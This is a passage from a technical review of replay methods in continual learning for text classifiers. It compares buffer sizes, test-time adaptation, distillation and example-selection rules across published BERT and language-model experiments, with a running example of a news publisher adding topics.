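| i | Yelp 38.2 | AG News 83.9 | DBpedia 95.4 | Amazon 50.3 | Yahoo 67.9 | 67.1 |
| ii | DBpedia 75.0 | Yahoo 53.7 | AG News 86.0 | Amazon 58.1 | Yelp 50.7 | 64.7 |
| iii | Yelp 23.6 | Yahoo 36.8 | Amazon 25.0 | DBpedia 94.5 | AG News 93.8 | 54.7 |
| iv | AG News 70.4 | Yelp 33.2 | Amazon 39.8 | Yahoo 46.1 | DBpedia 33.4 | 44.6 |

The paper's summary gives 64.7% for order iii, but the individual scores average 54.7%, which is also the figure that the overall 57.8% requires.

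In training order i, AG News and DBpedia both ended at 0.0% accuracy without replay. Replay restored DBpedia to 95.4%, although random draws from the buffer would have included only about 590 of its texts, or 42 per category, after training on DBpedia ended.

Replay helped much less in question answering, where no class lacks examples. It raised F1 from 53.1 to 57.9, about a third of the way to the 67.8 reached with joint training.

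Tao and colleagues varied the interval between replays from 10,000 to 115,000 new examples. They kept the replay rate at 1%, so longer intervals meant replaying more examples at once, up to 1,150. Probe accuracy was only a little worse at the longer intervals. But a probe tests the encoder, and the classifier's own accuracy could still fall a long way between replays.

### Adapting the model to each test text

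De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also used the buffer when classifying new texts:

1. A separate copy of BERT, which never trains, turns every stored example into a vector.
2. The same copy turns the test text into a vector and finds the 32 stored examples nearest to it.
3. A temporary copy of the classifier trains on those 32 examples for 30 updates.
4. The temporary copy classifies the test text, and the program then discards it.

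If $W$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\tilde{W}$ for those of the temporary copy, the updates reduce

$$\lambda\,\lVert \tilde{W} - W \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln P(y_k \mid x_k;\, \tilde{W})$$

where $K$ is 32 and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The first term keeps the temporary weights close to the originals, and the second is the cross-entropy loss on the retrieved examples.

Adaptation raised the replay model's accuracy from 57.8% to 70.6%. The gain depended on retrieving similar examples, since random ones gave only 58.2%. Accuracy also rose with the number of neighbours retrieved, from 68.4% with 8 to 71.6% with 128.

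However, this accuracy is weak evidence that the model itself remembers the old classes. Adaptation without replay reached 68.8%. In order iv, it raised accuracy on DBpedia from 8.1% to 95.1%, although the model had never learned that dataset properly. Much of the accuracy evidently came from the stored labels, as it would in a classifier that looks up the most similar examples.

When the buffer held a random 10% of the examples, replay and adaptation together reached 67.6% accuracy, and with 50% they reached 70.3%. Even the smaller buffer held 57,500 texts, or about 1,700 per class. A publisher with only ten anchors would have fewer examples than the method retrieves for a single text.

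Adaptation is also slow. Classifying the 38,000 test texts takes 1.14 million updates, about 63 times as many as the original training. In question answering, about 15 updates per text were enough, and using that number here would halve the computation. Running many texts in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

### Why did a smaller buffer do better?

*How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (Araujo, Balabin and colleagues, 2022) reports similar accuracy from replay alone, using the same datasets, orders, learning rate and 1% replay rate but storing only 10% of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.3% with a random 10% of each dataset stored, and 71.0% with reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far.

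| Replay without adaptation (%) | Order i | Order ii | Order iii | Order iv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, everything stored | 67.1 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Araujo and colleagues, random 10% stored | 70.9 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 72.7 | 70.3 |

Buffer size can't explain the difference, because the smaller buffer did better. More than half of the difference comes from order iv, where the earlier model had again failed to learn DBpedia properly and scored 33.4% on it. But even if that score had matched joint training's 95.9%, order iv would have averaged only 57.1%, so something else must have differed too.

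One possible explanation is the number of updates in each replay. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues report making one update on the 100 examples, while Tao and colleagues count four, assuming batches of 32. Because Adam's updates are all of similar size, four could correct the model considerably more than one. The timing of the last replay could also matter. With a replay every 10,000 examples, the last one comes 5,000 examples before the end and is followed by about 156 updates on new data alone.

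The 2019 paper also gives the replay interval as 10,000 examples in one place and 10,000 training steps in another. If a step meant a batch of 32, the whole run would have included only one replay. A single replay is very unlikely to have restored accuracy on AG News to 83.9% in order i, so the interval was almost certainly 10,000 examples.

The later result is the better estimate of what sparse replay can achieve, because Araujo and colleagues averaged five runs for each order. They also added test-time adaptation in order ii and found no significant improvement with randomly filled buffers. Adaptation may therefore have helped so much in the earlier experiment because it made up for poor training.

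Araujo and colleagues also increased the buffer from 10% to 70% of the data, but most methods did not improve. The low replay rate may explain why. The model replays only about 5,700 examples in the whole run, and even a 10% buffer holds ten times that many. At this rate, a buffer of a few thousand texts might work almost as well.

### One stored example per class

Zheng and colleagues tested BERT with a far smaller buffer of one stored example per class. They trained the whole model on each new task's full data, usually for five epochs. Their plain replay method trains on the stored and new examples together. The table gives final accuracy over all classes for the smaller BERT, with the number of stored examples in brackets. The topics come from AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo.

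| Final accuracy (%) | Topics (25) | CLINC150 (150) | Banking77 (77) | FewRel (80) | TACRED (40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 23.6 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Plain replay | 51.9 | 63.1 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| CLSER | 57.2 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| DER++ | 64.8 | 69.1 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 55.0 |

On CLINC150, plain replay must have preserved many old classes. The newest task makes up a fifteenth of the score, so even if the model got every item in it right, its accuracy on the 140 older intents was at least 60%. Without replay, accuracy on those intents was at most 12%. This is stronger evidence that replay protects old classes than the few-shot experiments give, because here the whole encoder could change during training.

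Replaying one example per class still leaves a large loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that jointly trained generative models average 96.4% on the same five groups of classes. If BERT could match that, plain replay would have recovered about 40% of the gap. The loss builds up over many rounds. Plain replay's accuracy on CLINC150 averaged 82.3% over all stages of training but was 63.1% after the last. The publisher is adding classes only once, so it can expect to lose less.

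The larger BERT gave almost the same averages, 49.3% for plain replay and 55.5% for DER++.

How much accuracy one stored example per class preserves also depends on how the model is trained on the new classes. Qin and Joty's few-shot model also replayed one sentence per relation but ended at 63.7% accuracy on FewRel, compared with 40.3% here. Its later tasks had five sentences per relation instead of 420, and most of its encoder stayed frozen. Training on fewer new examples and updating fewer weights may therefore preserve as much accuracy on the old classes as storing more examples.

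### What distillation adds

DER++ and CLSER combine replay with distillation. DER++ compares the scores that the current model gives each stored example with those of a teacher, an earlier version of the model. It penalises the squared difference:

$$L = L_{cross} + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \lVert s(x) - s_T(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $B$ is a batch of stored examples, $s$ and $s_T$ are the current and teacher scores, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. CLSER keeps two extra models, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, and uses the scores of one of them as the target.

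The penalty strongly corrects some score changes that cross-entropy corrects only weakly. Suppose a stored match report scores 3 for Sports, 1 for World and 0 for both new topics. If training lowers the Sports score to 2, the probability of Sports falls from 0.81 to 0.61, but the prediction stays correct. Cross-entropy pushes the Sports score back up with a slope of 0.39, whereas the squared difference has a slope of 2 before weighting. The teacher's scores also contain more information than the label because they include how strongly the report resembles a World item.

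DER++ beat plain replay by 4 to 13 points on all five groups of classes with both sizes of BERT. CLSER was less consistent and did slightly worse than plain replay on the topics with the larger BERT.

These comparisons count only the stored examples, but Zheng and colleagues' versions of DER++ and CLSER also store teacher models. A copy of BERT, with 110 million weights, takes up far more space than all 15,000 training requests in CLINC150. If storage is the only constraint, keeping more examples is the obvious alternative. Distillation is more useful when privacy rules limit how many texts the publisher may keep.

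Freezing the old class vectors takes even fewer resources. With the same buffer size, Zheng and colleagues report an average of 56.7% for the smaller BERT when these vectors were frozen and the encoder kept training. This version beat DER++ on every group except the topics.

### Repairing the output layer afterwards

Kim and colleagues tested whether a few stored examples could repair a model after training had finished. They froze everything in Llama-3.2-1B except the output layer and trained that layer for three epochs on a sample from all the tasks so far. By the end of the sequence, the sample had between 64 and 180 examples, a little over one per class. This training took between 48 and 135 small updates.

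| Dataset and training method | Final accuracy before (%) | Final accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77, sequential | 27.0 | 50.6 |
| CLINC150, sequential | 47.6 | 67.5 |
| TACRED, sequential | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| TACRED, DER++ | 35.4 | 59.1 |
| Average | 35.9 | 59.7 |

The average gain of 23.8 points is about 39% of the gap to joint training. In this test, the model gets no information about which task a text belongs to, unlike in the test where Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer on each old task's full data. On TACRED, the model trained with DER++ scored slightly lower than the one trained without replay, so replay during training had no visible benefit once the output layer had been repaired. However, they ran each combination only once.

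The repair also made the newest classes less accurate. Average backward transfer improved from −69.7 to −17.1 points, partly because accuracy just after learning each task was lower. The published figures imply that this accuracy averaged about 97% with the original output layer and 75% with the retrained one. Retraining on one example of each class lost some of what the model had learned about the newest classes from plentiful data. The publisher has only five items per new topic, so it could use all of them in the repair and would have less to lose.

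There are two more reasons for caution. Kim and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training data after every task, which requires keeping all of that data, or at least a new sample for each repair. Their unrepaired models also did much better than in their other experiments. Sequential fine-tuning of the same model on CLINC150 ended at 47.6% in this experiment, compared with 5.9% in the others, so the size of the gain may depend heavily on the training settings.

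### What larger buffers buy

Duong, Tran and Tran (2026), in *ICARE*, varied the buffer while training RoBERTa on reviews, encyclopedia articles, news and questions in turn. They combined replay with distillation and set the number of stored examples as a percentage of the new data. Unlike most researchers, they reported old and new classes separately:

| Stored examples, relative to new data | Old classes (%) | New classes (%) | Training time (minutes) |
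|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.8 | 81.4 | 162 |
| 5% | 89.6 | 80.8 | 168 |
| 50% | 91.3 | 78.1 | 235 |
| 80% | 92.5 | 77.1 | 281 |

Storing 80 times as many examples raised accuracy on the old classes by 4.7 points and lowered it on the new classes by 4.3. Even the smallest buffer held about 50 texts in the last round, or roughly four per old class. The figures are averages of only two runs. The setting also seems unusually easy, because fine-tuning without stored examples or distillation scored 83.2% on the old classes, whereas in the other BERT experiments it lost most of the old classes.

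Scores also rise slowly with memory size in generative models. *FOREVER* (2026) tested two replay methods with Qwen3-0.6B on SuperNI, a collection of varied language tasks. Increasing the memory from 2% to 50% of each task's data raised the average score from 42.5 to 46.4 with one method and from 41.2 to 45.4 with the other. Both gains average less than one point per doubling of the memory.

A larger replay memory does not always help. In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), replay on eight language tasks gave average scores of 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.38 as the memory setting rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Fine-tuning without replay scored 0.35. These differences may be mostly noise, because scores on individual tasks varied by 0.03 to 0.09 between runs. Training with the largest memory took over 40% longer than with the smallest.

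Smaller models may need more stored examples than larger ones. *MIITA* (2026) reports that, with a memory of 1%, replay methods become substantially less accurate as the language model gets smaller, and attributes this to small models having less capacity to absorb and retain knowledge. Replay can still help a model of 110 million weights, as BERT's accuracy with one stored example per class shows.

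### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training each method closed. Araujo and colleagues' figure is based on de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' scores for sequential fine-tuning and joint training. It would be 87% if Tao and colleagues' joint training score of 78.9% were used instead. The figures for Zheng and colleagues are based on the assumption that jointly trained BERT would match the generative models' 96.4%. All the scores combine old and new classes.

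| Experiment | Buffer size | Replay | Accuracy without and with the method (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues | All examples | 100 per 10,000 new | 18.4 → 57.8 | 71% |
| The same, with test-time adaptation | All examples | 100 per 10,000 new | 18.4 → 70.6 | 95% |
| The same, with test-time adaptation | 10%, about 1,700 per class | 100 per 10,000 new | 18.4 → 67.6 | 89% |
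| Araujo and colleagues, reservoir sampling | 10%, about 1,700 per class | 1% of new examples | 18.4 → 71.0 | 95% |
| Qin and Joty, few-shot FewRel | 1 per class | Together with new examples | 34.0 → 63.7 | 83% |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain replay | 1 per class | Together with new examples | 15.3 → 48.1 | About 40% |
| Zheng and colleagues, CLSER | 1 per class, plus teacher models | Together with new examples | 15.3 → 53.1 | About 47% |
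| Zheng and colleagues, DER++ | 1 per class, plus a teacher model | Together with new examples | 15.3 → 55.0 | About 49% |
| Kim and colleagues, output layer only | 1 to 2 per class | 3 epochs after training | 35.9 → 59.7 | About 39% |

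## Which old examples should be kept?

In experiments on text, carefully chosen examples have beaten a random sample by a point or two at most, as long as the random sample gives every class or task its fair share. Rules that fill the buffer with only some of the classes have done far worse than random sampling. There are four main ideas about what to keep, and they would give the publisher different Sports items:

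| Idea | Sports items it favours | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples, near the class centre | Ordinary match reports | They represent the class and are less likely to have wrong labels |
| Uncertain examples, near the boundary with another class | Reports on transfer fees | They show where Sports ends and another topic begins |
| Examples the model is about to forget | Items that the second round turns into errors | Replaying items the model still gets right wastes effort |
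| A random sample | A bit of everything | It roughly preserves the mix of items in the class |

Mask-BERT uses a version of the first idea that also favours distance from the novel examples.

### Random sampling from a stream

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of examples that arrive one at a time, even when their total number is unknown. The first $M$ examples fill a buffer with $M$ places. After that, the $N$th example enters with probability $M/N$ and replaces a stored example chosen at random.

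Suppose the buffer has two places and four news items arrive in the order A, B, C, D. A and B go straight in. C enters with probability 2/3 and, if it enters, replaces A half the time, so A stays with probability 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. D enters with probability 2/4, so if A is still in the buffer, it stays with probability 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A's chance of being in the final buffer is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, the same as D's.

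When every item has an equal chance of being kept, a small buffer will often miss rare classes. If only 1% of the items in a long stream are about Sports, a buffer of ten will contain no Sports items about 90% of the time.

### Seven rules on the same stream

Araujo and colleagues compared seven rules, including reservoir sampling and plain random storage, in a BERT experiment on five datasets with a 10% buffer. The accuracies are averages over the four dataset orders, and the training times come from a single run.

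| Rule | What it stores | Accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | A uniform random sample of everything so far | 70.99 | 49 |
| Plain random | A random 10% of each dataset | 70.29 | 45 |
| Smallest margin | Examples whose correct class is barely more or less probable than its closest rival | 69.68 | 80 |
| Ring buffer | The latest examples of each class, in equal numbers | 69.45 | 51 |
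| Maximum loss | Whole batches with a high loss | 63.67 | 46 |
| Near-centre | Examples whose CLS vectors are closest to their class average | 61.56 | 136 |
| Surprise | Examples that make the model's uncertainty jump compared with the previous batch | 60.90 | 87 |

The top four rules are within 1.6 points of each other, and none was best every time. The smallest-margin rule did best in order i and the ring buffer in order ii. Judging by the spread between runs, reservoir sampling's lead over plain random sampling is about one standard error. The near-centre rule's deficit of 9.4 points is more than seven standard errors, so it can't be due to chance.

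Araujo and colleagues mainly blame unbalanced buffers. Each new dataset produces high loss and surprise, so the loss and surprise rules replaced examples from early datasets with recent ones. The near-centre rule favoured examples close to those already in the buffer, which left little room for later datasets. The buffer held 57,500 examples and each dataset had 115,000, so a rule that stored every example until the buffer was full would have filled it halfway through the first dataset.

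Two other results fit this explanation. When the buffer could hold 50% to 70% of the data, all seven rules performed about equally well. In question answering, which has no classes to lose, surprise and reservoir sampling tied at an F1 of 57.96, and the near-centre rule scored 56.63. But replay makes less difference in question answering, so a poor rule can do less harm there.

Imbalance does not fully explain the forgetting. In order ii, the surprise and maximum-loss rules stored many Yahoo examples, yet the model forgot much of that dataset. The researchers suggest that these examples were unrepresentative. They also suspect that distances between CLS vectors measure similarity in meaning poorly, which would hurt the near-centre rule in particular.

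### Surprise with equal quotas

A later experiment gave a surprise rule a balanced buffer. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, trained T5, a language model that writes its answers as text, on 15 language tasks in turn. They reserved the same number of places for each task and filled them with the examples whose text the model found least probable. For comparison, they filled the same quotas at random and also tested random storage without quotas. Final accuracy (%) was:

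| Buffer size | Random, no quotas | Random, equal quotas | Surprising, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.82 | 71.54 | 71.37 |
| 300 | 70.60 | 72.26 | 73.00 |
| 500 | 69.10 | 72.41 | 73.10 |
| 1,500 | 70.70 | 73.04 | 74.58 |

Equal quotas added 1.7 to 3.3 points compared with no quotas. Choosing surprising examples added at most 1.5 more points, and nothing with the smallest buffer, which held ten examples per task by the end. The benefit of quotas may be a little smaller than these figures suggest, because the version without quotas also stored examples during each task instead of afterwards.

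Selecting old examples by surprise helped more when replay was rare. With 300 stored examples, it added 0.9 points when one old example was replayed for every two new ones, and 1.7 points when one was replayed for every sixteen.

The quotas were per task, so the classes within a task could still become unbalanced. This seems to have happened when Hazard and colleagues measured surprise on the label alone instead of the whole text. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 61.2%, which was lower than with random storage and no quotas. They think the buffer probably contained only the classes with the most surprising labels. A publisher that uses the model's loss to choose anchors should therefore set a quota for each class.

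### Does this count against anchors near the class centre?

The poor result for the near-centre rule is only weak evidence against choosing anchors that way. Anchor selection takes K examples from each base class, so one class can't displace another, and it happens after the first round of training, when the complete dataset is available. In the experiment by Araujo and colleagues, the rule used distances computed from BERT's CLS vectors while the encoder was still changing and, early in the stream, had hardly been fine-tuned. Once the publisher has fine-tuned BERT on thousands of World and Sports items, distances within and between these topics should be more informative.

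The buffers also differed in size. One had room for about 1,700 examples per class, while the other had room for five anchors in a 5-shot problem, so a selection method that works for one may not work for the other.

There is little evidence for the near-centre rule on text. *Continual Few-shot Event Detection via Hierarchical Augmentation Networks* (2024) stores the one example closest to each class average, but using the rule doesn't show that it beats random choice. Mask-BERT's chosen anchors beat random ones by less than a point, which is well within the noise.

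*Sentence Embedding Alignment for Lifelong Relation Extraction* (2019) is the closest test of selecting examples from complete text datasets. It argued that stored examples should reflect the whole range of a task's data, not just its average. It proposed using K-means to divide the examples into as many clusters as there are places in the buffer, then keeping the example closest to the centre of each cluster.

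Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Text Classification with Information Disentanglement Based Regularization*, compared K-means selection with random selection. They trained BERT on AG News, Yelp and Yahoo in three orders and stored 1% of each dataset, or about 20 examples per class. Accuracy was 72.53% with K-means and 72.38% with random selection. K-means may have had little room to improve accuracy because their method also penalised changes in the features of old texts.

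### Evidence from images

Keeping examples near the class centre has worked better with images, usually in the form of herding. Herding picks examples one at a time so that the average of the chosen examples stays close to the class average. Suppose a class has three items at −3, 1 and 2, with an average of 0. The two nearest the centre are 1 and 2, which average 1.5. Herding picks 1 and then −3, because their average of −1 is closer to 0. It can therefore keep an outlier that balances the other choices.

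In *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018), accuracy was 63.6% with herding, 63.1% with random selection, and 59.1% with images chosen across a range of distances from the class average. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) found that herding beat random selection with all but one of the methods it tested, and also beat rules that favour uncertain images or those near a class boundary. It suggests that central examples matter more when there are few per class. *Uniform Herding* (2026), which gives every class an equal quota and reselects its examples after each task, also reports higher average accuracy with herding than with the alternatives it tested.

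The advantage depends on the rest of the training. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) found that switching from herding to random selection hurt plain fine-tuning more than two methods designed for adding classes. According to the paper, distillation partly compensates for poorer examples. In few-shot experiments, *Incremental Meta-Learning via Episodic Replay Distillation for Few-Shot Image Recognition* (2021) found that the images nearest the class centre were better than random ones in early rounds but not in later ones, after the features had drifted. The publisher is adding classes only once, so drift over many rounds is less of a concern.

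### Replaying what the model is forgetting

Unlike the rules above, the mix-cd method from *Which Pretrain Samples to Rehearse when Finetuning Pretrained Models?* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) selects old examples based on which ones the new training damages. The "cd" stands for collateral damage, the paper's term for examples that the earlier model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The method prioritises examples on which both models are confident, since an old example that the earlier model barely got right may be mislabelled or unusually hard.

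Finding these examples directly would mean running the changing model on all the old data again and again. Mix-cd avoids this by estimating where the damage lies:

1. Divide the old examples into groups, for instance by class and by their loss under the earlier model.
2. Replay a random sample of old examples during the first stage of new training.
3. Count how many replayed examples in each group show collateral damage. Training has to compute the model's predictions on these examples anyway, so the count needs no extra runs.
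4. Draw more examples from the damaged groups in the next stage, then update the counts.

If $n_k$ is the number of examples replayed so far from group $k$ and $u_k$ is the number of those that were damaged, the estimated damage rate and the chance of drawing from the group are

$$\hat{\alpha}_k = \frac{u_k}{n_k} \qquad\quad P(\text{draw from group } k) \propto \hat{\alpha}_k \times (\text{group's share of the old data})$$

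Suppose the publisher replays 20 Sports items with a high first-round loss and 20 World items with a low one, and finds that 8 of the Sports items and 1 of the World items are damaged. The estimated damage rates are 0.40 and 0.05. If the two groups are equally large, the next stage will replay about eight high-loss Sports items for every low-loss World item.

Bai and colleagues tested mix-cd on text, images and translation, replaying one old example for every ten new ones. In the text experiment, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, first learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and then learned to do the same for scientific statements. Mix-cd balanced old and new performance better than random replay in all three settings. Bai and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The text experiment kept the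 same kind of task, so it is only indirect evidence about adding new classes.

Keeping old examples that had a high loss before the new training gave the worst results in both classification experiments but the best results in translation. Bai and colleagues attribute the translation result partly to clean labels. Where labels are noisy, a high loss often means that the label is wrong.

Training an image classifier to distinguish bird species damaged its old bird classes the most. This adds to the concern that Mask-BERT's rule leaves out the items that most need replay, such as the publisher's reports on transfer fees.

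However, an old example's similarity to the new task does not always predict how much of it the model will forget. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found almost no correlation between the two for pretraining documents. They measured similarity in several ways, including by shared words, features and gradients, and every correlation was below 0.1 in magnitude. This may be because pretraining documents, unlike examples of old classes, do not belong to classes that compete with the new ones for the same output.

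One study predicted which old examples a model would forget. The researchers recorded what models forgot after fine-tuning on each of many tasks. For a new task, they measured forgetting on just 30 old examples and used the earlier patterns to predict forgetting on the rest. In most of their tests, replaying more of the examples they expected the model to forget reduced forgetting significantly compared with random replay. Choosing examples by perplexity (how improbable the model finds a text) or by gradients did not. The models predicted held-out old text better than with random replay, but did not improve significantly on separate benchmark tasks.

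Other recent results for generative models also show modest gains. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the model has forgotten each example since its last replay, and replays the most forgotten ones more often. Compared with uniform replay, this raised the average score of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights by 0.4 to 1.0 points. *SPRInG* (2026) adapts a model to individual users' writing. On ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, its score-based buffer beat a random one by 0.016 in one setting and 0.005 in another.

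### When is the choice likely to matter?

With very few anchors, a random selection can represent a class poorly. If a fifth of Sports items concern the business side of sport, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five random anchors include none of them. With 20 anchors, the chance is about 1%. If 5% of the old labels are wrong, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five random anchors has a wrong label.

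Choosing items near the class centre helps to avoid wrong labels but is more likely to leave out the business items. K-means covers the class better but may pick an anchor from a cluster of mislabelled items. The publisher could reduce both risks by first discarding items that the first-round model got wrong and then spreading the anchors across clusters. In a preliminary experiment by Bai and colleagues, discarding such items was enough to beat ordinary random replay.

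Experiments give mixed results on how much selection helps when the buffer is tiny. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) tested a rule that chooses images to cover as much of the feature space as possible. The rule beat random selection by 2.4 points with about two images per class, 3.1 with ten and 1.2 with 60. For text, selecting examples by surprise gave no benefit with ten examples per task. The two experiments used different rules and different data, so neither settles whether the publisher should choose its five anchors carefully. When the buffer holds most of the old data, there is little selection to do.

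With only ten new items, a trial second round without replay takes little compute. The publisher can then run every World and Sports item through the resulting model to see which ones it has forgotten, rather than estimating this as the researchers had to. Jin and Ren found that prioritizing examples known to have been forgotten consistently beat random replay, although they thought it required too much compute for very large collections of old data.

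Choosing only forgotten items would still be risky with five anchors per class. If all five Sports anchors were reports on transfer fees, the model might forget how to classify match reports. A mix of ordinary and forgotten items would be safer, and the publisher could compare it with random anchors on held-out World and Sports items. This comparison is possible only if the publisher still has the old data when the new topics arrive.

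## When does replay fail or make things worse?

In text classification, replaying old examples has nearly always beaten replaying none, so replay seems to rarely do harm. But a model can fit its anchors perfectly and still misclassify other old items, and in some simple models replaying an old example provably increases forgetting. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from image networks and linear models, so its relevance to the publisher depends on how well their assumptions fit a pretrained BERT with a handful of anchors.

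### Memorising the anchors

Mask-BERT trains on the same few anchors for up to 150 epochs, which is easily enough to memorise them. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, examined why replay works despite this. They trained image classifiers on five tasks in turn, with 50 or 100 stored images per task and equal numbers of new and stored images in each batch. The networks overfit the stored images, but replay raised average accuracy by 60, 9 and 7 points on three increasingly difficult datasets.

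They explain this with the loss landscape, in which each setting of the network's weights is a location and the loss is its height. After the first task, the network is in a valley where the loss on the old classes is low. Training on new images alone takes it out of that valley. With replay, the network first moves in large steps towards a solution for the new task, then turns when the loss on the stored images rises, and continues along the side of the valley.

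To test this, Verwimp and colleagues measured the loss on a straight line between the weights before the second task, $w_1$, and after it, $w_2$:

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_1 + \alpha\,w_2$$

The loss on old test images rose steadily along the line, with no hump in the middle, so $w_2$ lies in the same valley or on its edge. The same was true after five tasks. The loss also did not rise between two networks that had replayed different random images.

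Training ends near the edge of the valley, where a few stored images give a poor estimate of its shape. At $w_2$ the loss on the stored images is close to zero, but the loss on other old images has already risen. Similarly, in the two-feature example, the anchor's margin rose to 3.2 while the margin of a neighbouring base text fell to −0.6.

Verwimp and colleagues tried to move the network back from the edge by training it on only the stored images for up to 20 updates after each task. The table gives the final accuracy (%) without and with these updates.

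| Stored images in total | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 72.9 → 82.3 | 87.1 → 90.0 | 90.2 → 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of objects) | 46.7 → 47.4 | 65.1 → 66.2 | 70.7 → 70.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet (25 classes of objects) | 25.7 → 29.8 | 39.7 → 42.3 | 46.6 → 47.4 |

The extra updates helped most with small buffers on MNIST and Mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

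The publisher's buffer is as small as any of these, so memorisation is at least as likely. Two other differences favour the publisher. BERT is pretrained, so similar texts already have similar features, and fitting one match report should help with others. The publisher also has only ten new items, whereas these networks trained on thousands of new images, which kept moving them towards the edge. The publisher would gain little from extra updates at the end. Updates on the anchors alone would lower the Business and Science scores, and including the ten new items would just extend the second round of training.

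Memorisation also makes the anchors useless for measuring forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method for further pretraining that adjusts the amount of replay according to the loss on the replayed data, so the method can respond only to forgetting that raises this loss. The publisher therefore needs to measure forgetting on World and Sports items that it never trains on, even if this leaves fewer to choose anchors from.

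### How replaying one example can damage another

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that replay can make forgetting worse even when the labels contain no errors and one set of weights solves both tasks. The paper studies linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each round of training moves the weights the shortest distance that makes every prediction in that round exactly right. Gradient descent does this when the model has more weights than examples.

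Three weights are enough to show the effect. The correct weights are (0, 1, 0), and training starts from (0, 0, 0). The old task has two examples, A = (1, 0, 0) with target 0 and B = (0.1, 0.1, 1) with target 0.1. The new task has one example, C = (0, 0, 1) with target 0.

| Training | Weights afterwards | Error on A | Error on B | Total squared error on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task: A and B | (0, 0.010, 0.099) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
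| Then C alone | (0, 0.010, 0) | 0 | −0.099 | 0.0098 |
| Or C with B replayed | (0.495, 0.505, 0) | 0.495 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Or C with A and B replayed | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning C sets the third weight to zero, which removes almost all of the prediction for B. If the model replays B, the first two weights have to compensate. B multiplies each of them by only 0.1, so they must change a lot, and the change in the first weight ruins the prediction for A. Replay removes a small error on B, but the large new error on A makes the total error 25 times what it would have been without replay.

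Replaying A alone would change nothing, because the model still gets A right. Replaying both restores the correct weights. This kind of harm requires at least three weights, because one new example and one old example that points in a different direction are enough to determine two.

Replaying a randomly chosen old example can increase forgetting even on average. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues constructed a pair of tasks for a model with three weights where replaying one such example multiplies the expected forgetting by at least 1.4. They also proved a version of this result for models with many weights and many replayed examples. The harm occurs only when the tasks are related in a particular way. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) analyses tasks with random inputs, and Mahdaviyeh and colleagues point out that more replay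 always reduces forgetting in that setting if the tasks share a solution.

The researchers found a similar effect in a small network that classified handwritten digits. When it learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 and 6 first and then 1 and 7, replaying two old images increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. They suspect that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 make the first task sensitive to which images are replayed. If they drew the two images at random without a quota for each digit, both would also show the same digit about half the time.

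This test did not measure the main benefit of replay in class-incremental learning, which is that fewer old images are mistaken for new classes. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues scored the old task by comparing only the scores of the two old digits, so no old image could be classified as a new class. Replay might have reduced those mistakes even while it made 0 and 6 harder to tell apart.

Two of the proofs' assumptions fit the publisher's model. It has far more weights than training examples, and joint training shows that one set of weights can handle old and new classes well. The other assumptions fit less well, because fine-tuned BERT is linear only if the encoder is frozen, and it is trained with cross-entropy loss, under which a small error in a score often leaves the prediction unchanged.

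The mechanism could still operate in the output layer. Most texts share a direction in feature space, so replaying a Sports anchor also raises the Sports score on World items. A buffer with Sports anchors but no World anchors could therefore make accuracy on World lower than it would be without replay. Mask-BERT avoids this by giving each class an equal quota of anchors.

### During the new training or after it?

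Mask-BERT mixes the anchors with the new examples. The alternative is to learn the new classes first and replay the old ones afterwards. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a linear model and found that replaying afterwards is better when the tasks differ enough.

Each of their tasks $t$ has its own correct weights $w_t^*$. Forgetting is the increase in the squared distance between the model's weights and those of the old task. For two tasks, its expected value has the form

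$$F = c_1\,\lVert w_1^* \rVert^2 + c_2\,\lVert w_1^* - w_2^* \rVert^2 + \text{a term for label noise}$$
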